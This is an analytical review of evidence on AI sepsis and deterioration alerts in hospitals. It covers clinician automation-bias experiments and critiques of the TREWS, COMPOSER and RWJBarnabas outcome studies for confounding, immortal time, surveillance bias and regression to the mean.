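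In the best-known experiment, published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without them. In three of the vignettes, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. Without AI predictions, the clinicians were right 73% of the time, according to AHRQ PSNet, a federal patient-safety site. The biased predictions made them markedly less accurate.

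In a follow-up study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians in nine states chose treatments for similar patients. Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with the AI, which was wrong about at least one condition in three of those six. On the conditions where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time unaided and 50% of the time after seeing the wrong prediction. Unnecessary treatment rose from 40% to 55%, and failure to treat rose from 31% to 41%. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness may account for a little of the decline.

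The researchers also hid the wrong predictions from 134 of the clinicians, who saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. Unnecessary treatment returned to its unaided level, at 41%, but failure to treat stayed at 42%. These clinicians had ticked a box saying they understood that the message was not an opinion, but many apparently still took it as a sign that nothing was wrong. Clinicians on a ward could read the absence of an alert the same way. Any harm the alert system caused like this would not appear in the TREWS table, which includes only patients who had an alert.

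Studies of radiologists have found more extreme results. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. There was also some under-reliance, since even the most experienced readers departed from a correct suggestion about 18% of the time. The gap was smaller in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in which radiology residents chose the right management in 84.0% of assessments with a correct risk estimate and 67.3%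 with a deliberately wrong one.

An experiment on sepsis treatment complicates this picture. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases and asked them to choose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. Five specialists had already rated every option without seeing the AI's advice. That advice was often poor, and physicians who always followed the single recommended treatment would have chosen a top-rated option 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose a top-rated option 56.3% of the time. Those without AI advice did so 47.1% of the time, and chance could explain the difference between these two groups.

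The advice did influence the physicians, who chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. The influence was not clearly stronger when the advice was good. But when the advice was poor, they tended to pick a plan one step away from it, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the drugs, and that plan was often better. This probably explains much of the difference from Jabbour and colleagues' results. With 14 to 16 options, the physicians could accept part of the advice. A reviewer who must confirm or dismiss an alert can't do that on the screen, but can order a lactate test and decide later.

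### Explanations and gentler advice

The 2023 trial tested whether reviewers could catch a model's mistakes if they saw why it had flagged a patient. The explanations showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but they did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An imaging study in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* had a similar result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

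*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* attributes such results to mental shortcuts. People tend to treat an explanation as another reason to agree rather than make the effort to check it. Interfaces that force users to think first reduce over-reliance, but users find them harder to work with. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that explanations can occasionally increase trust in a wrong recommendation. The starred measurements in TREWS may have neither helped nor harmed clinicians, who had little time to study them.

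In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, physicians picked a top-rated treatment significantly less often with less directive advice than with the plain recommendation. Those who saw a list of two or three options to consider did so 47.9% of the time, and those who saw options to avoid did so 42.9% of the time. Both formats were meant to leave more room for independent judgement. Several physicians complained about the list of options to consider, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

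### What a vignette leaves out

Participants in vignette experiments answer every case, but on a ward the most common failure may be that nobody responds to the alert. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, and attributes this as much to workload and alert fatigue as to the model. Survey answers are therefore weak evidence of how staff handle repeated alerts during a night shift.

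The physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study were paid $75 and reviewed cases at a time of their own choosing, without the interruptions of a hospital shift. They took a median of 106 seconds per case. The TREWS records give some idea of how the pressure of clinical work affects review. Clinicians were 6% less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if their unit had recently had many alerts, and about 20% more likely to dismiss a true alert in the evening or at night.

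Vignettes also leave out knowledge of the patient and the chance to check again, both of which help reviewers. A nurse who has looked after a patient for two days knows whether he is usually this confused, and can go back in half an hour to see whether he is worse. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object that experiments which count a wrong diagnosis as harm ignore the tests and follow-up it might prompt. A doctor who confirms a false sepsis alert may find the real problem, such as a bleed, while looking for the infection. Vignettes also put no patient at risk, whereas in practice fear of missing a case could make reviewers check more carefully, or could make them confirm anything doubtful.

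*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* tested physicians in a more realistic setting. They examined a mannequin in a simulation suite, with a researcher playing the bedside nurse, before they received safe or unsafe AI advice on treating sepsis. They still saw only six patients. Vignettes are good evidence that wrong output can lead clinicians towards a wrong answer, but the effect on a ward could be larger or smaller than in any of these experiments.

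### When review costs more than it saves

Whether review is worthwhile depends partly on how accurate the alerts are without it. The next table applies the rates at which TREWS clinicians confirmed alerts (71% of true alerts and 25% of false ones) to 1,000 evaluated alerts from three models. Only the middle row describes a real system.

| Share of alerts that are true | True alerts not confirmed | False alarms dismissed |
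|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 708 |
| 27% (TREWS) | 78 | 545 |
| 80% | 233 | 149 |

Reviewers spare 708 patients unnecessary treatment and miss 15 who need it with the poor model, but they miss more patients than they spare with the very good one. If every alert would otherwise lead straight to treatment, review at the TREWS rates does more good than harm only if missing a case is less than about seven times as bad as treating somebody unnecessarily. Missing a case is probably much worse than that for a patient going into shock, but it may not be for a stable patient with a mild fever.

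Reviewers' error rates would vary with the model. People who see 19 false alarms for each true one tend to stop looking closely, and would then miss more than 15 of the 50 true cases. Reviewers of a very accurate alert might learn to confirm nearly everything, which would preserve the alert's benefit but mean they caught few of its errors.

A hospital can keep review and still catch some of the missed cases by having a nurse recheck patients a few hours after a clinician declines to confirm their alerts. About one in eight of the alerts that TREWS clinicians declined to confirm belonged to a patient who met the definition of sepsis at some point in the stay, so the nurse would have to check about eight patients to find one case. Some patients whose doctors were right the first time would have developed sepsis by the second check.

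## Studies that compare patients by how clinicians responded to the alert

A hospital that has switched an alert on everywhere can still compare patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly with patients whose alerts they confirmed late or not at all. This takes little extra work because the software already records each response. The study most often cited for the value of prompt confirmation uses this design. Roy Adams and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, including the developers of TREWS, published it in Nature Medicine in 2022.

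### The TREWS cohort and its result

TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals during the study. Adams and colleagues analysed 6,877 of them, or 1.2%. These patients met the definition of sepsis, had an alert before their first antibiotic and received that antibiotic within 24 hours of the alert.

The conditions leave out roughly half of the patients with sepsis. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* reports more than 17,000 sepsis cases in over 760,000 encounters with TREWS. At that rate, 590,736 patients would include about 13,000 with sepsis. Leaving out patients who were already on antibiotics makes sense, since an alert can't speed up a treatment that has already begun.

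Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of the 6,877 patients. Of these patients, 14.6% died in hospital, compared with 19.2% of the other 2,657. Adjusting for how the patients presented and how ill they were reduced the difference from 4.6 percentage points to 3.3 (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). If prompt confirmation caused all of the adjusted difference, it prevented about 140 deaths among the 4,220 patients.

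Patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed also had less organ failure and shorter stays. Among patients the system had also marked as high risk, the adjusted difference in mortality was 4.5 percentage points (0.8 to 8.3). This subgroup result adds little to the overall one, because a larger absolute difference is expected where more patients die and the overall result falls well within the interval.

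The paper's abstract gives the relative reduction as 18.7%, but its table of main results gives 18.18%. The abstract's figure matches a separate analysis of antibiotic timing, so it may have come from the wrong analysis. The difference is too small to matter clinically, but readers may see either figure. Inside Precision Medicine reported 18.2%, and ADLM, an association for laboratory medicine, was still quoting 18.7% in 2025.

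Adams and colleagues used only data from after TREWS went live because an alert can change which patients are labelled as having sepsis. Staff who are looking for sepsis find milder cases, so the death rate among labelled patients falls even if the alert saves no lives. Comparing patients from the same period avoids that problem, but it leaves no group without the alert, so the study can't estimate the package effect.

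### Who was in the comparison group

Of the 2,657 patients without a prompt confirmation, 817 had an alert that a clinician confirmed after more than three hours. For the other 1,840, clinicians dismissed the alert or never evaluated it.

Accounts of the study often leave out that clinicians dismissed some of the alerts. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* describes the comparison group as patients whose alerts staff did not evaluate within three hours, and Hadweh and colleagues call the alerts "unaddressed". Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) criticize the study in their reply, *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, but even they at one point describe the group as patients evaluated late.

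The mixture matters because the remedy depends on what caused the harm. A hospital needs faster reviewers if the cause was late confirmation, more accurate reviewers if it was wrong dismissal, and someone to follow up alerts if nobody opened them. The overall death rate of 19.2%, about 510 deaths, is consistent with any of these explanations. The 817 patients whose alerts were confirmed late could have had the same death rate as the rest of the group, or they could have had a rate of 15%, in which case the rate among the other 1,840 would have been 21%.

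A different comparison group could have reversed the result. Nemati and colleagues note that patients with sepsis outside the analysis, including those the alert missed, had lower raw death rates than the promptly confirmed patients. Using them as the control group would make prompt confirmation look harmful. That would be a poor comparison because those patients may have been less ill, but the group that Adams and colleagues chose may also have differed in how ill its patients were.

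The analysis also leaves out all patients who turned out not to have sepsis. Henry and colleagues counted 5,256 alerts that clinicians confirmed for such patients. The mortality comparison therefore omits any harm to them from unnecessary antibiotics or from a missed diagnosis of something else.

### Why clinicians confirmed some alerts sooner

Confounding by indication arises when clinicians choose an action because of something about the patient that also affects the outcome. Here, for example, a high lactate level, which predicts death, could have led clinicians to confirm an alert promptly. Lactate was above 2 mmol per litre in 75% of the patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed and 61% of the others. By this measure, the first group was sicker and should have done worse.

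But a high lactate also makes sepsis easier to recognise, and staff usually order the test because they already suspect something is wrong. When the result is high, the doctor may already be working through the sepsis bundle and confirm the alert because it agrees with that plan, in which case the patient would have had early antibiotics anyway. When a patient has no lactate result, the doctor may suspect a different illness, and treatment may take hours to start with or without an alert.

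Adjusting for the lactate level doesn't fully solve this, because whether someone ordered the test is also informative. Nemati and colleagues point out that Adams and colleagues neither reported how many patients in each group had a lactate test nor adjusted for whether patients had one. TREWS may be especially prone to this problem because, as Henry and colleagues explain, it sent an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. By then the treating clinicians could often see the same sign.

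Short staffing is another possible confounder. A nurse with too many patients may open the alert late and also give worse care. Adams, who specialises in causal inference, told Freethink that such environmental factors had little effect on how clinicians responded. The adoption data broadly support him, since a unit with many recent alerts was only 6% less likely to evaluate the next one within three hours. However, alert counts are a rough measure of how busy a ward is and a poor guide to how many nurses are on duty.

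An invented calculation shows how strong a confounder would have to be. Both rows assume that prompt confirmation does nothing at all:

| Unrecorded factor | Share of promptly confirmed patients | Share of other patients | Risk of death with the factor | Apparent reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-staffed ward | 30% | 36% | 1.3 times as high | 1.6% |
| Nobody yet suspects sepsis | 20% | 50% | 1.6 times as high | 14% |

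Staffing would explain less than a tenth of an 18% reduction in deaths, but the doctor's prior suspicion of sepsis could explain most of it. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele helped devise, gives a more general threshold. A single unrecorded factor equally associated with prompt confirmation and with death would need a risk ratio of about 1.75 with each to account for the whole reduction. That is a fairly strong association to find after adjustment for severity, but it is not implausible for a factor as informative as the doctor's prior suspicion.

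On balance, the recorded differences also made prompt confirmation look better. Adjusting for them removed more than a quarter of the raw gap, even though the promptly confirmed group had higher lactate levels. The unrecorded differences may not bias the comparison in the same direction, but it would be unwise to assume that they cancel out.

Antibiotic timing offers a rough check on whether the effect is too large to be believable. Scientific American reports that TREWS helped staff start treatment nearly two hours sooner. In the New York data described earlier, each hour of delay in antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of death. At that rate, saving two hours would lower an 18% risk of death to about 17%, a reduction only a third as large as the adjusted difference. The rest could come from other care that follows a confirmation, such as fluids or closer monitoring, from a larger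 benefit of faster treatment in these patients, or from confounding.

### Random alerts that appeared to save lives

Nemati and colleagues tested the design on imaginary alerts that no clinician saw and that therefore could not have helped anyone. They used old emergency department records from UC San Diego (231,441 visits) and Grady Hospital in Atlanta (431,780 visits). For each patient, a computer simulated repeated flips of a fair coin, starting at triage, and recorded an alert at the first heads.

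They then assigned each patient an imaginary response to the alert. If a patient had a lactate result above 1 mmol per litre when the alert arrived, a second, biased coin flip gave them a 60% chance of joining the "study arm". All other patients, including those with no lactate result, went to the "control arm". Finally, like Adams and colleagues, they kept only patients who met the definition of sepsis and received their first antibiotic within 24 hours after the alert.

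| | San Diego, study arm | San Diego, control arm | Atlanta, study arm | Atlanta, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 658 | 2,745 | 1,614 | 5,942 |
| Median hours to antibiotics | 2.2 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Died in hospital | 3.3% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The imaginary alert seemed to bring antibiotics forward by about two hours and to prevent between a quarter and a half of deaths. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, lactate level, signs of inflammation and SOFA score, the odds of death were still 2.21 times as high in San Diego's control arm and 1.6 times as high in Atlanta's. The difference disappeared only when they also adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate result.

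This is strong evidence that the design can produce a large false benefit, and that the usual adjustments may not reveal it. It is weaker evidence that the TREWS result is false, because Nemati and colleagues wrote a rule that created the confounding they later found. The rule put only patients with a lactate result in the study arm, whereas real clinicians confirm alerts for many other reasons.

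The two San Diego arms also appear to have differed far more than the TREWS groups. Lactate was above 2 mmol per litre in 82.2% of the San Diego study arm and 11.9% of the control arm, compared with 75% and 61% of the TREWS groups. This comparison is fair only if Adams and colleagues also counted untested patients in the total. A smaller imbalance in testing would probably produce a smaller false benefit. The TREWS researchers could settle much of this by adjusting their analysis for whether each patient had a lactate test before the alert.

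The reply is a preprint, and its authors have competing interests. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded Healcisio, a UC San Diego start-up, and Shashikumar also worked on the COMPOSER study. Suchi Saria also has a competing interest, because she founded Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS. Any hospital with suitable records can repeat the coin-flip test, so the test doesn't depend on anyone's good faith.

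### Deaths and recoveries before a response

Clinicians can usually confirm an alert only while the patient is alive. Patients who die before confirmation therefore fall into the comparison group, which raises its death rate. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed must have survived from the alert to the confirmation.

Suppose that 1,000 patients have an alert and that confirming it doesn't affect survival. Twenty die in the first half hour, before any clinician has responded. Clinicians then confirm the alerts of 600 of the 980 survivors, chosen at random, within three hours. Later, 15% of each group die, which is 90 of the 600 and 57 of the other 380. An analyst who counts the 20 early deaths in the unconfirmed group compares 90 deaths in 600 patients (15%) with 77 in 400 (19%) and finds a false benefit of four points.

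The real bias in the TREWS study was probably much smaller. Every patient in the analysis had received an antibiotic after the alert, so anyone who died before getting one was excluded. Only patients who got an antibiotic and then died within three hours, with the alert still unconfirmed, could distort the comparison this way. About 104 deaths like this, or one in five of the deaths in the comparison group, would be needed to account for the whole 3.3 points. Ten would account for about 0.3 points.

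Including only patients who received an antibiotic after the alert creates a different problem, because it selects them by something that happened after the clinician responded. Suppose again that prompt confirmation makes no difference and that 15 of every 100 patients die. All 100 promptly confirmed patients get antibiotics. Of 100 others, 20 recover without antibiotics and are therefore excluded. The death rate is then 15% (15 of 100) among promptly confirmed patients and 19% (15 of 80) among the others.

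The error can also make prompt confirmation look harmful. If nobody in the second group recovers without antibiotics but five of the 15 deaths occur before treatment, the study counts only ten deaths among 95 patients, and the group's measured death rate falls to 10.5%. To judge which error is larger, researchers would need to follow every patient who had an alert, whatever treatment came later.

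### Designing the analysis as if it were a trial

Target-trial emulation can avoid such problems of timing and selection. Researchers first specify the randomised trial they would ideally run, including who could join, when follow-up would start and what each arm would involve. They then imitate it as closely as they can with existing records.

A trial of prompt confirmation would have to enrol patients at the time of the alert, before anyone knows who will turn out to have sepsis or receive antibiotics, so it would include patients with false alarms. It would compare two strategies, confirming the alert within three hours and not confirming it in that time. During this three-hour grace period, a patient's care is consistent with both strategies until someone confirms the alert.

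Researchers usually solve this by copying each patient's record and putting one copy in each arm. They drop a copy from the analysis when the patient's care stops matching that arm's strategy. If a doctor confirms the alert after 70 minutes, they drop the copy in the "don't confirm" arm at that point. If three hours pass without a confirmation, they drop the copy in the "confirm" arm. If a patient dies after half an hour and no doctor has confirmed the alert, her death counts in both arms because her care had matched both strategies.

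In the invented example, both arms begin with 1,000 copies and have 20 early deaths. In the "confirm" arm, 600 of the 980 survivors remain, so each remaining copy counts as 980/600, or 1.63, patients, and the 90 later deaths count as 147. In the "don't confirm" arm, 380 remain, each counting as 2.58 patients, and the 57 later deaths also count as 147. The false benefit disappears because both arms now have 167 deaths per 1,000.

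The weights in the example were simple because clinicians chose patients at random. With real data, researchers must estimate the chance that a clinician would confirm each patient's alert, using what was in the record at the time, such as vital signs, lactate tests, cultures already ordered and the number of patients on the unit. If the clinician's decision depended on something that nobody recorded, the weights will be wrong. The method deals with immortal time and selection by later treatment, but confounding by indication can remain.

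"Confirm the alert" is also an odd instruction for a study to imitate, because confirming an alert means judging that the patient has sepsis, and no ethical trial would order doctors to make that judgement for half of their patients. A more realistic trial would assign a reviewer to check the chart within three hours and let the reviewer decide whether the patient has sepsis. A study imitating that trial would compare alerts that were evaluated within three hours with alerts that were not, and would count a prompt dismissal as a successful review. With good enough records, this comparison could estimate the review effect while the alert is on, but still not the package effect.

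### Commentary and later evidence

Adams and colleagues described their result as an association and called for large randomised trials to confirm it. Other accounts were less careful. Scientific American's headline credited the algorithm with cutting deaths, and the World Economic Forum (2022) wrote that patients were 20% less likely to die of sepsis "because" of it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* called the study a "prospective multisite trial". The study was prospective and multisite, but nobody assigned patients to a quick or slow response.

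Experts outside the project were mostly favourable. Mark Sendak, who works on Duke's Sepsis Watch, praised the study in Scientific American but hoped for standardised trials with outside partners who have no stake in the result. David Bates and Ania Syrowatka of Harvard, who wrote the journal's accompanying comment, *Harnessing AI in sepsis care* (2022), worried about how to spread the benefit. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) quotes their warning that hospitals already struggle to work with many vendors.

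Coverage of the system still mainly cites the 2022 papers as evidence on outcomes. MedCity News (2026) says they showed lower mortality, and Healthcare Dive repeats the company's summary that patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on alerts in time. The system has spread well beyond Johns Hopkins. Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced that it was using the software at 13 hospitals and planned to extend it to its other hospitals in Ohio and Florida.

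Cleveland Clinic had first tried the software at its Fairview Hospital, on more than 3,330 patients in 2024 and early 2025. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic to expand AI sepsis detection*, false alerts fell tenfold compared with the older tools, the number of identified cases rose by 46%, and seven times as many patients had an alert before antibiotics. These large improvements in the alert should give reviewers more chances to speed up treatment. Becker's gives no figures for deaths. Death rates before and after the change would also be hard to compare, because many of the additional patients identified may have had milder sepsis.

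## Studies that compare outcomes before and after an alert is switched on

A before-and-after study compares the outcomes of patients treated before a hospital switched an alert on with those of patients treated afterward. The earlier patients provide the comparison group that the TREWS analysis lacked. The alert and its review usually start together, so the difference in outcomes is an estimate of the package effect. Confounding by indication is less of a problem, because the study includes patients whether or not a clinician confirmed their alerts. The main danger is that something else at the hospital changed between the two periods.

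### Other changes, trends and bad years

When hospitals switch on an alert, they usually also train staff and put somebody in charge of the programme, and they often rewrite their treatment protocols in the same months. If deaths then fall, the training or the new protocol may be the reason. Deaths may also have already been falling for years, or the earlier period may have included a wave of COVID-19. A study that compares only the average death rate in each period will count all of these effects as the alert's.

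Regression to the mean can also bias these studies, and it is easy to miss. An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, because part of what made it bad was chance. Suppose a hospital averages 100 sepsis deaths a year, and chance typically moves the count by about 10 in either direction. If 120 patients die one year and the managers respond by buying an alert, deaths will probably return to about 100 even if the alert does nothing. The alert would then appear to have reduced deaths by 17%. Hospitals that have just had a good year have less reason to buy an alert, so the hospitals that do buy one may disproportionately be those where deaths were about to fall anyway.

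### How more diagnoses lower the death rate

The TREWS researchers avoided comparing patients from before and after the launch because staff who receive sepsis alerts label milder cases as septic. Epidemiologists call the resulting error surveillance bias. In this invented hospital, the alert saves nobody:

| Invented figures | Year before the alert | Year after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with obvious sepsis | 400 | 400 |
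| Deaths among them | 60 | 60 |
| Patients with mild sepsis | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 4 | 4 |
| Patients labelled as septic | 400 | 500 |
| Death rate among labelled patients | 15% (60 of 400) | 12.8% (64 of 500) |

Sixty-four people die of sepsis in each year. In the first year, the records list the mild sepsis cases as pneumonia or a urinary infection, so the study doesn't count them. In the second year the study includes the mild cases, which adds patients but no deaths, and it reports a 15% relative reduction in the sepsis death rate.

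Researchers can avoid this by counting deaths among all patients, whatever their diagnosis, but a real benefit to 400 people is hard to detect among 20,000. A better solution is to run the model silently for some months before switching the alert on, then use the model's score to choose patients in both periods.

### COMPOSER and the forecast of 11.4%

Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 patients who met the definition of sepsis within 12 hours of arriving at two emergency departments in San Diego. Of these, 5,065 came during the 705 days before the hospital switched COMPOSER on in December 2022, and 1,152 during the 145 days after. In-hospital mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. Chance could easily explain this difference, since a simple calculation from the two rates gives a 95% interval from a fall of 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.1.

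The study's main result is larger, a reduction of 1.9 points, because the researchers measured it from a forecast of what mortality would have been after December 2022 without the alert, rather than from 10.3%. The forecast came from a Bayesian structural time-series model, a method developed by analysts at Google that companies have used to estimate how an advertising campaign affects sales.

The model treats each month's death rate as the sum of an underlying level, a regression and noise. The level can drift from month to month and has its own slope. The regression links the death rate to the season, the number of emergency patients, which of the two departments treated them, and the patients' age, sex, other illnesses, SOFA score and COVID-19 status. The researchers fitted the model to the months before the alert, then ran it forward through the next five months using the new patients'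 recorded characteristics but not their deaths. Because the drift and the weight of each characteristic are uncertain, they used 1,000 random draws of plausible values. The average of the results is the forecast, and their spread gives its margin of error.

Comparing the death rate with a forecast that accounts for the season can show a benefit even when the rate hasn't changed. For example, if a hospital's sepsis mortality is normally 10% over the year but 11% in winter, and the hospital switches its alert on in December, a rate of 10% that winter is lower than forecast.

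For San Diego, the model forecast a death rate of 11.4% (interval 9.8 to 13.0). The observed rate was 9.5%, which gives the 1.9-point reduction (0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives over five months. Only 0.8 points of this reduction, or about 9 lives, come from an actual fall in the death rate. The other 1.1 points, or about 13 lives, come from a forecast rise that did not occur.

Some rise was reasonable to expect, because the period with the alert ran from December to April, and Boussina and colleagues cite earlier research showing that patients with sepsis do worse in winter. But the model had only 23 full months of data from which to estimate a trend, a seasonal pattern and the weights of all the other characteristics. Those months included the winters of early 2021 and 2021–22, when COVID-19 was filling hospitals. Adjusting for which patients had COVID-19 wouldn't fully account for the effect of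 crowded hospitals on other patients. If the model treated those two winters as typical, it would have forecast too many deaths for the third.

Death rates from a similar hospital without the alert would have shown whether that winter was bad elsewhere. Boussina and colleagues had no such data, since all their emergency departments used COMPOSER.

Surveillance bias could also account for part of the result. The departments saw about 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before the alert and 7.9 a day after it, an increase of 11%. Winter or a busier hospital may explain the increase. If it came entirely from mild cases that would previously have been missed, there were about 110 such cases. In the extreme case that none of these patients died, the death rate without them would have been 10.5%, which would account for the whole observed fall. This extreme case is unlikely because the study's definition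 of sepsis required at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, which excludes many mild infections, and because the typical patient was equally ill in both periods, with a median SOFA score of 2 and a median lactate of 2.4.

The evidence that COMPOSER changed treatment is stronger than the evidence that it reduced deaths. Staff completed the sepsis bundle for 48.3% of patients before the alert and 53.4% after it. The forecast was 48.4%, close to the earlier rate, so the estimated improvement hardly depends on the forecasting model. Patients also received intravenous fluids on time more often (59.3%, against a forecast of 53.9%), and the rate of timely antibiotics rose slightly, from 82.8% to 84.6%. Boussina and colleagues write that the departments had no other quality improvement projects at the time. However, the COMPOSER project itself included surveys of nurses, teaching sessions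 and regular feedback, so a hospital that installed only the software might not see the same change.

### Whether the alerts could have saved 22 patients

As calculated earlier, about 240 of COMPOSER's alerts over the five months would have been for patients with sepsis. At the forecast death rate of 11.4%, about 27 of those patients would have died without the alert. To save 22 lives directly, the alerts would have had to prevent about four in five of those deaths, far more than any sepsis treatment prevents.

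This calculation is approximate. The figure of 240 assumes that COMPOSER was as accurate in use as in earlier tests, and the patients it flagged may have been sicker than average. The alerts may also have helped patients who never had one. Boussina and colleagues speculate that the project made staff more aware of sepsis in general. If so, much of the benefit came from that awareness rather than from the alert or the nurse's review of it, and a good teaching campaign might have achieved the same. The lower end of the study's interval, 0.3 points or three to four lives, is much easier to reconcile with the number of alerts.

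Mortality fell significantly at the "safety-net" hospital, which serves many patients who have little access to care elsewhere, but not at the specialist referral centre. An alert may help more where staff would otherwise recognise sepsis late. But bundle completion rose at both hospitals, so better treatment does not easily explain why mortality fell significantly at only one. Something else may have changed at the safety-net hospital that winter. The difference may also be due to chance, since a significant result at one site and a non-significant one at the other are not, by themselves, evidence that the two effects differ.

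### Antibiotic timing and the nurse's answer

Boussina and colleagues offer an explanation for the fall in deaths. When nurses said they would notify the physician, patients with sepsis received antibiotics sooner. This is the one part of the study that deals with the review step separately. The researchers used a regression to relate the nurse's answer to the hours between the patient's arrival and the first antibiotic, after adjusting for age, sex, illness and how busy the department was. Each answer's result is a difference from a reference group, which is evidently the alerts that nurses closed without answering:

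| Nurse's answer | Antibiotics sooner by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Will notify MD immediately | 20.0 hours | 7.5 to 32.4 |
| Sepsis treatment/workup in progress | 19.2 hours | 4.6 to 33.7 |
| No infection suspected | 13.2 hours | −0.1 to 26.6 |

The other two rows make it very hard to argue that telling the physician brings antibiotics forward by most of a day, as the first row alone seems to show. A nurse chooses "in progress" when somebody has already begun to deal with the problem, so her answer can't have caused the early treatment. A nurse who suspects no infection doesn't alert the physician, yet her patients also seem to have had antibiotics about 13 hours sooner, although the interval just includes zero.

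The most likely explanation is that the reference group was unusual. Nurses left about 70 alerts unanswered over the five months. If a fifth of those were for patients with sepsis, the reference group had about 14 people in it, and a few who received antibiotics very late would make every answer look beneficial. A nurse who opens and closes a chart without answering the alert may be overwhelmed or may think the patient seems well, and either could delay antibiotics.

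Comparing the nurses' answers with each other is more informative. Patients whose nurses chose "will notify" received antibiotics 6.7 hours sooner than patients whose nurses suspected no infection, but only 0.8 hours sooner than patients already in treatment. The 6.7-hour difference probably overstates the effect of escalation. Nurses notify the physician when a patient looks infected, and physicians treat such patients promptly even without a call. The times were also measured from the patient's arrival rather than from the alert, so some patients may have received antibiotics before the nurse saw the alert.

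Escalation may well have helped some patients, since a nurse who messages a doctor about possible sepsis will sometimes be the first to raise it, but the table can't show how often this happened. The analysis covers only patients who had sepsis, so it leaves out the alerts that nurses correctly dismissed. Boussina and colleagues also did not measure whether the system led to unnecessary antibiotics for patients without sepsis.

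### RWJBarnabas and its rapid response teams

Thomas Nahass and colleagues published a much larger before-and-after study in NEJM AI in July 2026. It covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals, where the software notifies the rapid response team directly when a patient's Epic Deterioration Index passes 60. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, 23.1% of these patients died in hospital before the change and 18.6% after it. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of death were 18% lower (adjusted odds ratio 0.82).

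Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, calls this an 18% reduction in mortality, but 18% is the reduction in the odds of death, which is noticeably larger than the reduction in risk when deaths are this common. An odds ratio of 0.82 would lower a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, a fall of 3.3 points, or 14%. The raw fall was 4.5 points, so roughly a quarter of it reflects recorded differences between the patients in the two periods.

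Surveillance bias is a smaller worry here than in a study of diagnosed sepsis, because this study selects patients by their score, but it is still possible. The score uses 31 items from the record, including vital signs and nursing assessments. If staff began to check patients more often once the alert was on, they would record more brief spikes above 60 in patients who were never in great danger. Early treatment could have the opposite effect, by keeping some patients below 60 and leaving a sicker group above it.

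Staff called the rapid response team in 25.3% of high-risk stays before the alert was switched on and 37.5% after, so the alert changed what they did. More than six in ten high-risk stays still had no call. Pennic describes rules that account for some of these. The software sends no notification if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

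The additional calls are probably not enough to explain the fall in deaths. They amount to about 12 in every 100 high-risk stays. If those 12 patients had the average risk of dying, fewer than three would have died without the alert, so even preventing all of those deaths would not lower mortality by the full 3.3 points. The patients may have been sicker than average, or the teams may have reached other patients sooner than before. If neither is true, part of the improvement had another cause.

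The fall in deaths could have had many other causes. In an interview for Cheney (2024), *RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%*, Andy Anderson, the group's chief medical officer and a co-author of the study, listed what the hospitals had done to reduce deaths over the previous two years. Besides the deterioration index, they had introduced a sepsis alert, a standard set of orders for treating sepsis and a review of patients' deaths, and had worked on staffing, beds and ventilator care in their intensive care units. The effort began when leaders analysed their mortality figures after the pandemic and saw room for improvement, and regression to the mean is likely in that situation.

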